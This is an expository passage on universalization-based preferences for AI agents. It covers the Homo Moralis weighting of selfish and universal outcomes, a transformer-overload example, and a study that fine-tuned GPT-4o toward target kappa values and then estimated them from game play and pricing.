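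Putting tasks first would be a problem for the transformer, because a household agent whose task is to save as much as possible will move its load however much blame it is assigned, unless the designer lets it give up at least 1 unit. The number of agents that change their plans also matters. The transformer still burns out if 500 of the 1,000 agents stop moving their loads, but not if 700 do.

RECON also needs a central monitor that can identify harmful joint states and observe or predict what all the robots do. One company could run such a monitor for its own agents, but competing suppliers would have to share data or accept one run by an outsider. The method assumes that robots don't affect one another's movements or task rewards, which is false for household agents if their purchases change the price of electricity.

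### Mixing the actual and the universalized outcome

A designer can also build the universalized outcome into the agent's own preferences. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, study people who maximize

(1 − κ) u(x, y) + κ u(x, x)

Here u(x, y) is a person's payoff from doing x when the other person does y, and u(x, x) is that payoff if both do x. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person is purely selfish, and at 1 they do whatever would be best if everyone did it. In a model where people can't see each other's preferences and tend to meet others of their own type, Alger and Weibull find that evolution favors mixtures of these two motives.

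For a household agent that expects nobody else to move, u(x, y) is +1 and u(x, x) is −9 for "always move the load". The score is

(1 − κ) × 1 + κ × (−9) = 1 − 10κ,

so the agent leaves its load alone if κ is above 0.1. The threshold is the same if it expects everyone else to move, because the comparison is then between −9 for moving and −10(1 − κ) for leaving. With κ = 0.5 and a free choice of probability, an agent that expects nobody else to move would choose about 0.256, close to the best common policy.

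In a version for larger groups, Alger and Weibull (2016) describe the moral part as wanting others to do likewise with some probability. For the transformer, this can give a different answer from a weighted average. Suppose the agent imagines that each of the other 999 agents independently copies it with probability κ and otherwise does nothing. With κ = 0.2, it expects about 200 copies, sees no danger and moves its load. It leaves the load where it is only if κ is above about 0.28. The designer therefore has to decide whether κ is a weight on the universal outcome or a probability of being copied.

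Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained a selfish version (κ = 0) and a moral version (κ = 0.5) of the older model GPT-4o on preferences of this kind. Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, with the reasoning and the best strategy written out. Describing these preferences in a prompt had not produced stable behavior.

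The researchers then estimated κ from how each version played three types of game.

| Player | κ used in training | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | – | 0.05 |
| Selfish version | 0 | 0.17 |
| Moral version | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Human participants | – | 0.10 |

The moral version came fairly close to its target, but the selfish version moved away from its own. Lu and colleagues suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because u(x, y) and u(x, x) are then nearly equal. The small training set may also have contributed.

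One result looks like universalization rather than a habit of cooperating. In one game, two players who both cooperate get 45 points each, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. Each player is equally likely to move first. If everyone cooperates when moving first and exploits when moving second, they average 50 points, more than the 45 they would get by always cooperating. The moral version of GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time when moving first but only 32% when responding to cooperation. In games where mutual cooperation gave each player 55 points or more, it always returned cooperation. The original GPT-4o returned cooperation at least 90% of the time in every game.

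The researchers also had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers, in three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. The moral version charged the lowest prices, which fell below the ordinary competitive level when the prompt encouraged competition. Low prices are good for customers, but the formula implies higher ones if u counts only a seller's profit, because giving weight to "what if we both charged this?" pushes prices up towards the monopoly level. The training seems to have taught the model something looser than the formula, perhaps a general idea of acting morally. A designer who wants a κ-weighted agent to protect customers should include their losses in u.
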